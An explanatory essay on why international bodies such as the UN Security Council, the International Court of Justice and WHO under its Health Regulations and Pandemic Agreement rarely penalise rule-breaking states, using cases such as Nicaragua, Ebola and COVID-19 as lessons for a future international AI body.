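# Enforcement limits of international bodies and lessons for governing AI

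## What it takes to enforce a rule between states

States created international organisations such as the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization by signing treaties. Some of these organisations can make binding rules, which states are legally obliged to follow, but very few can penalise a state for ignoring them. Lawyers and diplomats have long worked around that gap in fields such as disease control and weapons inspection. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because governments and researchers are discussing what an international AI body could require of states and what would happen if a state refused.

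Enforcement means penalising a state for breaking a rule, or credibly threatening to. Compliance means behaving as the rule requires, for whatever reason. A state may comply for decades with a rule that nobody could enforce, or break a rule that carries a penalty because it gains more than the penalty takes away.

### States choose what binds them

Inside a country, a legislature can bind people who voted against a law, and police and courts deal with those who disobey. States have no such authority above them. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". It bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement measures.

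The general law of treaties, set down in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), is also based on consent. A state becomes a party to a treaty by signing, ratifying or otherwise accepting it. It must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A treaty creates no duties for states that have not joined it. An amendment does not bind a party that declines it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The main exception is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders once states in general accept it as customary law.

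A state can also limit what it accepts by making a reservation, a statement on joining a treaty that excludes or modifies a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it would undercut the treaty's purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so the other parties owe the reserving state no more on that point than it owes them. They are one kind of opt-out, a state's right to reject or reserve against a rule that would otherwise bind it.

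Courts depend on consent too. The International Court of Justice in The Hague is the UN's principal court. Its judgments bind the states in the case and cannot be appealed, but it cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative, and it can hear one only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so for a single dispute, through a clause in one of more than 300 treaties, or by a standing declaration that covers disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. According to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026), Iceland made such a declaration in February 2026, bringing the total to 75 of the UN's 193 members.

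A state can narrow even a declaration that is already in force. In August 2023 Canada added reservations to its own, including a requirement that other states give at least six months' written notice before suing. That is long enough for a government to rewrite its declaration before the case arrives. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, says the reservations together amount to an effective withdrawal.

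### A binding judgment that nobody could enforce

A ruling can be legally binding without being enforceable, as a 1986 case shows. On 27 June that year, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its military and paramilitary activities in and against Nicaragua. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may go to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary".

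Nicaragua went to the Security Council. The United Nations text of the draft resolution noted that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua, and called for "full and immediate compliance". The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record* (1986) shows that the delegate of Honduras accused Nicaragua of using the Court for propaganda. The United States vetoed the draft, according to *S/18428*, an entry on it by the research group Security Council Report. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, then adopted the resolution *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986) by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. It called for immediate compliance, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

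The judgment still bound the United States after the veto. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for every wrongful act it commits, whether or not anyone can enforce that responsibility.

### Five steps from rule to penalty

Enforcing a rule between states requires an obligation, a way to detect violations, a finding of breach, a consequence, and no easy way to leave the agreement. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective.

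The obligation has to be precise enough that a violation is recognisable. *Implementation and Compliance in International Law* (Burci, Chabert and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Thomas Franck's observation that vague standards make non-compliance easier to justify. A government can easily argue that it has met a duty to "cooperate" or "take appropriate measures".

Detecting violations depends on verification, which means checking through reports, inspections or other evidence whether a state complies. Verification under most treaties begins with states' reports on themselves, but many states do not write them. Burci and colleagues note that at the end of 2021 only 14 per cent of the parties to UN human rights treaties had met their reporting duties fully and on time. Inspectors can gather better evidence, but they usually need the state's consent, given either in advance or for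 each visit.

A finding of breach is a formal decision by an authorised body that a state has broken a rule. Without one, each government judges the evidence for itself, and may judge it by who presents it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and forces it backed of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many allies concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. Roberts adds another explanation, that governments must sometimes find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to punishing a violator.

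Some bodies can make a finding but cannot impose a penalty. They can then refer the matter to another body with the power to act, usually the Security Council.

A government may also consider leaving the treaty. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. For those that do not, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. A state that leaves has no future duties under the treaty but remains liable for what it did while it was a party. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Trump administration ended a friendship treaty with Iran in 2018, after the International Court of Justice, in a case Iran had brought under that treaty, ordered the United States to make sure that its sanctions did not affect such things as medical care. In 2023 Iran still won part of another case under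 the same treaty, because the United States had frozen the Iranian funds at issue before it left.

### Who can impose a cost

The Security Council has the strongest powers on paper. Under the Charter, it can determine that a threat to the peace exists and order states to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender. If these measures are inadequate, it can authorise force. All UN members agree to carry out its decisions, including members that are not on the Council. This is as close as the UN comes to a supranational rule, which is applied by a body above the state and binds a state even if it did not agree to that particular rule.

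In practice the Council's power is narrower. It acts on threats to peace and security, and a late report or a missed technical standard will rarely count as one. It also relies on member governments to apply its sanctions and supply its troops. Above all, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each of the five can therefore block any penalty against itself or a friendly state.

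The great powers would not have joined the United Nations without the veto. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, had let any Council member block action and had faltered without the United States. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and how Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto and torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The sponsoring governments argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on such serious obligations "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

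They have used the power often. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes with a known author up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China cast the two most recent vetoes in the UN Security Council, against a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's ambassador had called the draft an attempt "to punish the victim", according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). During the Cold War, the Council imposed only two sanctions regimes, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. The General Assembly now holds a debate after each veto, which causes some embarrassment but has no legal effect. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the UN Charter that all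 five permanent members ratify, and Security Council Report does not expect one soon.

An international body can also act against its own members, mostly by limiting their participation. A UN member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure was beyond the member's control. The Assembly can suspend a member's rights or expel it, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can veto action against itself here as well. Losing a vote may also matter little to a government that has already decided to ignore the organisation.

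Enforcement is then left to other states, which may respond with lawful but unfriendly acts, such as closing an embassy. An injured state may go further and take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes the offender to push the offender back into compliance. If a serious breach of a treaty specially affects one party, the Vienna Convention also lets that party suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

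How much pressure states can put on a rule-breaker depends on whether they have something it values to withhold. This is easiest in trade. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts the World Trade Organization, where members exchange concessions and can bring claims against each other, with human rights treaties, which involve no such exchange. A government that responded to torture abroad by torturing people at home would put no pressure on the other state. States can also use trade leverage to enforce rules outside trade law through a market-access penalty, which denies trade, routes or finance to a state that fails a standard.

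There is some evidence that penalties matter. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that an enforcement mechanism is the main design choice that could make treaties more effective. But governments also want each other's business in trade and finance, so treaties in those fields might do better than most even with weaker penalties.

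### When breaking a rule pays

Much of the debate about arms control in the late 1950s concerned how to catch cheats. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought this was only half the problem. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A simple inequality captures the point. It is an illustration, and nobody can measure its terms with any precision. Breach pays when

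B > p × q × L

where B is what the state gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that others detect the breach, q is the chance that they then agree it was a breach and act, and L is the loss they impose.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 50 if other states responded jointly. If the chance of detection is 0.9 and the chance of a joint response to a detected breach is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5, so the state does better to break the rule. Perfect inspection would raise the expected loss only to 5. Raising the chance of a joint response to 0.3, with detection still at 0.9, would raise it to 13.5, and the state would do better to comply, as it would at any chance above about 0.22. If the chance of a joint response stayed at 0.1, the other states would have to threaten a loss of more than 111 to get the same result, and a threat that large may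 be hard to believe.

The inequality also explains why Iklé had little faith in responses that merely restore the position before the treaty. Such responses make L no bigger than B, so the violator can expect to gain unless detection and response are both certain. Iklé summarized the cheat's view as "Heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted in Roberts).

Sometimes q is low because the violator is a permanent member of the Security Council or has one as a friend. Often it is low because the breach threatens too few of the states that would have to respond. In 2001, Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments little interest in doing the same with Iraq. The terms are also not fully independent, because evidence from inspectors whom most governments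 trust makes detection likelier and makes it harder for those governments to pretend afterwards that they are unsure.

The model leaves out reputation and habit, which explain much everyday compliance. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011) notes that direct sanctions for violations are uncommon, so the case for complying often rests on a vague estimate of how much a bad reputation would hurt. Thompson, discussing Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), lists reputation, retaliation and tit-for-tat as reasons even a selfish state would often comply. States obey the rulings of the International Court of Justice in most cases, according to UN News' *What is the International Court of Justice and why does it matter?*, even though no police force can make them.

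High compliance can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Burci and colleagues point out that if a rule requires only what governments were already doing, nearly all of them will comply and almost nothing will change. Enforcement matters most when a rule requires a government to give up something it badly wants.

The World Health Organization administers the rules on disease outbreaks, and its members have negotiated a separate Pandemic Agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union coordinates the use of radio spectrum. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors into states to check on weapons materials. All of these bodies deal with dangers or technologies that cross borders, as AI does, and their powers stop at different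 points between setting a rule and penalizing a state that breaks it. People who want an international body for AI have taken several of them as models, often because of powers that the existing bodies may not have.

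## The World Health Organization and its outbreak rules

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can make rules that bind nearly every state, but it has almost no way to penalise a state that breaks them. The most important of these rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), set out what a government must do when an outbreak on its territory could spread abroad, and how far other governments may close their borders in response. States rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, because the older version covered only a short list of diseases.

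### Silence counts as consent

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, two ways to make law. Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds only the members that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Under Articles 21 and 22, the Assembly can adopt regulations on five technical subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease. These regulations come into force for every member except those that notify WHO's Director-General of a rejection or reservation before a deadline.

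Treaties often wait years for parliaments to ratify them, but a new health regulation binds a government that does nothing. In this way or by joining voluntarily, 196 states became parties to the 2005 Regulations. The arrangement still rests on consent, since any state can opt out before the deadline.

The most recent changes to the Regulations show how the opt-out works. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Most had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments took effect for them on 19 September 2025. Four states had until March 2026 because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that cut the period for objecting from 18 months to 10. The new text could not bind those four before September 2026. Different states can therefore be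 subject to different versions of the Regulations at the same time.

A state can exclude part of an amendment by making a reservation. If a third of the other states object and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote as incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations. A state can reject a whole amendment without anyone's approval, as the United States did in 2025, before it left WHO.

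The Constitution's one penalty is in Article 7, which lets the Assembly suspend the voting rights and services of a member that fails to pay its dues, or "in other exceptional circumstances". The Regulations do not tie this power to a breach of the outbreak rules, and it would be hard to use in an epidemic, because cutting off WHO's services to a country with an uncontrolled outbreak would put its neighbours at greater risk.

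### From the first cases to an emergency

When a provincial hospital admits several patients with an unfamiliar fever, Article 6 requires the government to assess the event using a decision chart annexed to the Regulations. Governments must always report a few diseases. For other events, officials use the chart to judge whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours and keep sending details such as case numbers and laboratory results. But the 24 hours run from the assessment, so a government whose local officials are slow to tell the capital can lose weeks without missing the deadline.

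Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as journalists or doctors, without waiting for that government to notify it. Under the same article, other states should tell WHO within 24 hours if they find, for example, an infected traveller from abroad. Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must try to get the government concerned to verify it. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply and share what it knows.

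This kind of verification is much weaker than in arms control, because WHO asks the state under suspicion for information about itself and has no right to send inspectors. It can offer to help assess the outbreak on site. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments changed the wording here from "may" to "should".

The Director-General then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and an Emergency Committee of outside experts but makes the final decision. If the government has not agreed after 48 hours, the process continues anyway. This is WHO's strongest power over a reluctant state, which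 can argue against a declaration but cannot block it.

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice", so a state does not break the rules merely by ignoring one.

Article 43 imposes duties on a state whose measures go further than WHO advises. The measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would give the same protection. If the state refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain the health reasons. It must also review the measure within three months. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) describes states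 as obliged to revise or remove measures that WHO finds unjustified, but the text of Article 43 only lets WHO ask a state to reconsider.

A country that suffers from such a ban can request consultations with the state that imposed it. If consultations fail, Article 56 directs the two governments to negotiation or mediation, and they may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General. Binding arbitration is available only if both states have accepted it. Disputes between WHO and a state go to the Health Assembly, which is made up of governments. States have hardly used these procedures. One likely reason is that a country facing an outbreak needs help from the governments it would be accusing. Another is that an arbitration award would probably arrive after the ban had ended.

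### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 was the first large test of how states treat WHO's travel advice. It began when a two-year-old boy in a Guinean village fell ill on 28 December 2013. WHO declared an emergency more than seven months later, on 8 August 2014. By January 2016 it had counted 28,602 cases and 11,301 deaths. WHO advised the affected countries to screen departing travellers, and advised against general travel bans.

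Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched for the entry rules of all 196 states parties in March and April 2015. They checked government websites first, then travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies when information was missing or contradictory. Of the 187 states with usable data, 58 (31 per cent) had exceeded or disregarded WHO’s advice. Forty-three (23 per cent) barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine or a medical certificate.

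Some of the restrictions made little medical sense. Afghanistan demanded a certificate that travellers were free of Ebola, although the disease can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms. Australia stopped processing visas for citizens of affected countries and cancelled some existing ones, but insisted that this was not a travel ban.

The study has limits. About a third of its data came from sources other than government websites, and it covered only the rules in force in one month, late in the epidemic. It also counted departures from advice, some of which may have been lawful under Article 43. But an independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for, and that the affected countries suffered economically as a result.

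*A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that several members had already failed to follow WHO's recommendations during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the first emergency under the 2005 rules.

### COVID-19 and Omicron

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the reporting rules and the travel rules both failed. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authorities' website rather than from a notification by the Chinese government. It asked China for verification the next day and received information on 3 January 2020, after the 24-hour limit had passed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a team of scientists published its genome on 11 January. The government did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. China maintains that it informed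 WHO and other countries promptly, and no international body has found it in breach of the rules.

WHO also delayed. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which he had set up at the Health Assembly's request, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it at the first meeting. The panel criticized governments more harshly, calling February a lost month because most of them had waited to see what would happen. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

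A separate committee reviewed how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic and put less blame on the text. It reported in 2021 that most of the rules were sound, but that many countries had applied them only in part, had not known them well enough or had deliberately ignored them. It proposed that governments regularly review one another's preparedness, as they already do with human rights at the UN.

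WHO recommended against travel restrictions when it declared the emergency. By 20 April 2020, according to the World Tourism Organization, all 217 destinations it tracked had introduced some. Some of these restrictions may have been lawful, because Article 43 permits extra measures with a scientific justification and governments knew little about the virus. According to Völkerrechtsblog's summary of studies of past outbreaks, restrictions delay the spread of a disease but do not prevent it, and the effect fades unless a government also tests people and traces contacts at home. A delay of a few weeks may still help a government whose medical stockpiles are empty.

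The Omicron variant is a clearer case of a country being penalised for reporting. South African scientists identified the variant, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to sequence viruses and detect new variants quickly. A country without that ability would have had nothing to report and would have avoided the flight suspensions.

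### When hiding an outbreak pays

A government deciding whether to report an outbreak faces a version of the calculation that Fred Iklé described for arms control. Suppose reporting costs the country 10 in lost trade and tourism and brings in foreign aid worth 2, for a net loss of 8. Hiding the outbreak costs 12 if other countries discover it, because the travel bans come anyway and nobody trusts the government's figures afterwards, and nothing if they don't. If the chance of discovery is 0.6, the expected loss from hiding is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, so the government does better to hide.

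If the aid rises from 2 to 4, the net loss from reporting falls to 6, and honesty becomes the cheaper choice. The tipping point is aid of 2.8. Other changes would have the same effect:

- Other states could impose milder bans, so that reporting cost less than 9.2 in lost trade.
- WHO could get better at finding outbreaks from unofficial sources, raising the chance of discovery above two-thirds.
- States could punish concealment, raising the loss on discovery from 12 to more than 13.3.

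These numbers are only an illustration, and they omit a lot. A government has a strong reason to ask for help early, because a hidden outbreak kills its own citizens and may grow too large to control. The decision may also fall to a local official who fears a superior and is not weighing national trade at all. Still, the Independent Panel saw the same problem in practice. It observed that health officials see only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak that might spread, and it wanted rewards for acting early.

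The example also shows why a ban that seems sensible to one government can harm the system. A state that closes its border may gain a little time, but it also gives the next country with an outbreak more reason not to report it. The harm from unreported outbreaks is then spread across many countries.

### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, states negotiated changes to the Regulations for about two years and nearly failed to agree. Financing, fairness and compliance were among the main disputes. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. They created a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or likely to do so, is overwhelming health systems or likely to do so, and threatens serious social or economic disruption. They also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under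 the Regulations.

Much of the new text is about help for poorer states. WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency, and must assess and publish what countries need. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism is meant to find money for surveillance and response. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes that advocates had wanted such a mechanism for years. But the amendments do not require any state to pay a particular sum. The mechanism relies on voluntary contributions, and states promise to support one another only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

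The amendments set up a States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the IHR. In 2022, the United States had proposed a compliance committee with authority to examine how well states were meeting their obligations. The committee that states agreed on is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", and must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. All states parties belong to it, and it must meet at least once every two years. Its purpose is to share good practice and encourage cooperation, and it has no power to find a state in breach.

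WHO scheduled the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026, in sessions of two and a half hours a day. The draft terms of reference listed subjects for the committee to discuss, including emergency management and measures that affect international traffic. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network, objected that the draft left out supervision of WHO's own duties, such as helping states get access to health products. They also warned that experts chosen by the committee's officers with help from WHO staff, rather than by states, could set the committee's agenda.

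### The amended rules in the 2026 Ebola epidemic

On 17 May 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to Völkerrechtsblog, it was the first declaration since the 2024 amendments and the first that any Director-General had made before convening the Emergency Committee. The epidemic involved the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. The temporary recommendations of 22 May, published in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), advised other countries not to suspend flights from the affected countries or refuse entry to travellers from them.

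Several governments banned entry anyway. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists bans by the United States, Canada, Jordan and Bahrain. Jordan and Bahrain acted on 19 May, before WHO issued its formal recommendations, but Canada announced its 90-day ban four days after the recommendations. The American, Canadian and Bahraini bans also covered South Sudan, where WHO had not documented the virus when it gave its advice. In June the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions too, and the European Commission replied that there was no evidence they were needed.

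When a few countries ban travellers from a state, that state can also lose flights to countries that have imposed no ban. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries would not admit people who had recently passed through it, including KLM's crews. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to rearrange its rosters because crew who had been in Uganda or Congo could not enter the United States for 21 days.

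Uganda had reported two cases by 22 May, both linked to Congo. By mid-June it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths and was calling the restrictions unfair, according to New Vision's *Health* (2026). WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, visited the country that month and asked governments to reconsider. He argued that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little against the disease, allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports. In July, after Uganda had gone three weeks without a new case, the African Union's public health agency was still asking the United States to lift its restrictions, according to a later report on allAfrica.

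The epidemic was far worse in Congo, which had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Governments had good reason to worry about travellers from there. Treating Uganda the same way is harder to defend, but the amended Regulations gave WHO no more power to stop it than the old ones had.

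### Missing penalties or missing money

Rhymer and Speare consider it a weakness of the Regulations that states face no clear consequences for ignoring the recommendations. WHO has argued that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply. A rival explanation for noncompliance is that many states cannot afford to comply.

A state's ability to detect outbreaks depends heavily on its money and capacity. The Regulations gave states five years, until 2012, to build the basic capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks. By November 2014, only 64 had told WHO they had done so. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* treats this weak implementation as a cause of the epidemic there. A fine would not have helped Guinea or Liberia find the first cases, and would have left them with less to spend on laboratories. Lack of money was a problem again in 2026. Völkerrechtsblog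 links the cancellation of about 80 per cent of the US aid agency's global health awards to the loss of thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks. It also says that American officials learned of the new epidemic only after it had crossed borders.

Poverty is a much weaker explanation for travel bans. Rhymer and Speare's figures for 2015 show that rich countries barred travellers about as often as the poorest ones:

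| Income group | States that banned entry | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 of 55 | 18% |
| Upper middle | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Lower middle | 18 of 57 | 32% |
| Low | 8 of 46 | 17% |

Limited capacity may have played some part, because a country with few isolation beds has more to fear from a single imported case. But wealthy countries also banned entry, including Australia and Canada in 2015 and Canada and the United States in 2026. A shortage of laboratories also cannot explain why China was slow to share what it knew in January 2020, because its scientists had already sequenced the virus.

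The Regulations have never had penalties, so their record can't show how well penalties would work. Penalizing a government for hiding an outbreak would require someone with the authority to establish what it knew and when, and states have not given WHO that authority. Excessive travel bans would be easier to penalize in one respect, because governments announce them, but the penalties would often fall on the rich countries that fund the response. The panel that reviewed the West African epidemic in 2015 suggested both insurance payments for countries that lose trade after reporting an outbreak and deterrents for states that impose excessive restrictions. In the 2024 amendments, states agreed to look for more money to help countries prepare, but they provided neither the insurance nor the deterrents.

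## The Pandemic Agreement and the states that left or refused

While governments were amending the International Health Regulations, they also negotiated a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Some of its early supporters wanted it to punish states that hid outbreaks, but the version the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 contained no penalties. In November 2026 the Agreement still bound nobody, because states had not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the medical products made from them. By then the United States and Argentina had left WHO, and several governments had rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations.

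### How the idea of sanctions faded

In March 2021 the European Council, WHO and more than 20 national leaders proposed a treaty on preparing for pandemics, according to Devex's *Will the World Health Assembly adopt a pandemic treaty*. *Pandemic Treaty* (Cullinan, 2021) reports that Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, twice proposed sanctions on countries that hid information about outbreaks, at a time when China was reluctant to cooperate fully with the group investigating the origins of the coronavirus. Spahn added that even an open democracy like Germany might keep independent investigators out unless a global rule required it to admit them. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, preferred incentives but said that "maybe exploring the sanctions may be important".

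The United States wanted to amend the existing Regulations first, which its officials thought would be quicker. Some campaigners agreed. Two writers for Third World Network argued that nine of the ten main recommendations from reviews of the COVID-19 response could go into the Regulations without a new treaty. Governments ended up negotiating the amendments and the treaty at the same time.

Sanctions did not get far. By May 2023 negotiators did not appear to be considering them, according to Ravelo (2023), in *Pandemic negotiations eye incentives instead of sanctions*. The drafts did contain milder powers to deal with states that broke the rules, and these shrank too. *Thematic Text Comparison* sets the first full draft beside the one of June 2023, and a second *Thematic Text Comparison* (2023) continues to October of that year:

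| Text | Arrangement for compliance |
|---|---|
| First full draft, early 2023 | The treaty's governing body must approve procedures that "address cases of non-compliance", including "remedies and actions" |
| June 2023 | The treaty itself creates an Implementation and Compliance Committee, which is "non-punitive" but can examine individual states |
| October 2023 | The parties may create such a committee if they think it necessary |
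| Adopted text, May 2025 | The parties will consider a "non-punitive" mechanism to support implementation, which can make non-binding recommendations |

Any party could have sent the committee proposed in June 2023 a written submission about compliance. If its members failed to reach consensus, the committee could have adopted recommendations by a three-quarters vote, so one friendly member could not have protected a state from criticism. Such a recommendation would have come close to a finding of breach, though without a penalty. Four months later, the committee had become optional.

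Governments did much of the bargaining in private, so the drafts show when an idea disappeared but not which government wanted it removed. Concern about sovereignty was certainly one reason ideas were dropped. At public hearings in 2022, some participants asked for a non-binding instrument that would leave countries free to set their own policies, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Sovereignty Implications of a Pandemic Instrument* (2022). The Irish news site Gript reports that negotiators dropped contested provisions after criticism from member states and legal observers.

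Some people who wanted a strong treaty opposed sanctions. Health Policy Watch's *Researchers propose soft incentives to encourage countries to implement pandemic agreement* describes researchers, mostly from the consultancy Spark Street Advisors, who thought sanctions would do harm and favoured technical help and reputational pressure on governments. They also warned against relying on governments to report on themselves, but the adopted Agreement relies on such self-reporting.

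### The text that states adopted

Governments missed their original deadline of May 2024 and extended it by up to a year. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Another 59 countries, including the United States, were absent, according to WSWS's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), an article on a socialist news site. Slovakia, which had asked for the vote, abstained, as did Italy, Poland, Israel, Russia and Iran. The full Assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day.

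The Agreement (WHO, 2025) includes a clause written to answer fears about sovereignty. Under Article 22, nothing in the treaty gives WHO's secretariat or Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The clause specifically rules out requiring a state to ban or accept travellers, impose vaccination or lock down.

Other articles make it easy to avoid a binding decision. A dispute between two parties about the treaty goes to arbitration only if both agree in writing. A party can make reservations that are compatible with the treaty's purpose, and it can leave after two years with one year's notice.

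Many of the duties are also worded so loosely that a breach would be hard to identify. During a pandemic, each party must "consider setting aside a portion" of the vaccines, tests and treatments it buys for countries that cannot meet their needs. A government that considers this and keeps everything has complied. Parties must strengthen disease surveillance "subject to the availability of resources". Health Policy Watch's *New pandemic agreement draft lands and finally text based negotiations can begin* had already pointed out how often phrases such as "where appropriate" and "voluntary" appeared in the contested parts of the March 2024 draft.

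A few duties are firmer. Under Article 9, each party must have a policy on attaching conditions to public money for pandemic research, so that the resulting products reach poorer countries in time. The policy must also cover publishing those conditions, but each government chooses what the policy says.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The Agreement's most concrete bargain is in Article 12, which sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would supply samples and the genetic sequence, which companies use to develop tests, treatments and vaccines. In return, participating companies would sign contracts with WHO and share these products.

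In a pandemic emergency, each participating company would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production as it is made. At least half of that would be donated, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the supplies according to health risk and need. Companies would also make annual payments, and the system might include licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

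Poorer countries have seen what happens without such a deal. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Its refusal led WHO members to adopt an arrangement in 2011 for sharing influenza viruses and some of the benefits. The arrangement does not cover other diseases, and during COVID-19 rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

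Genetic sequences make the bargain harder to arrange. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication, without needing a sample from China. Once a sequence is in an open database, a company may have little reason to sign a contract for it. An open database also lets scientists everywhere start work immediately when a disease is spreading.

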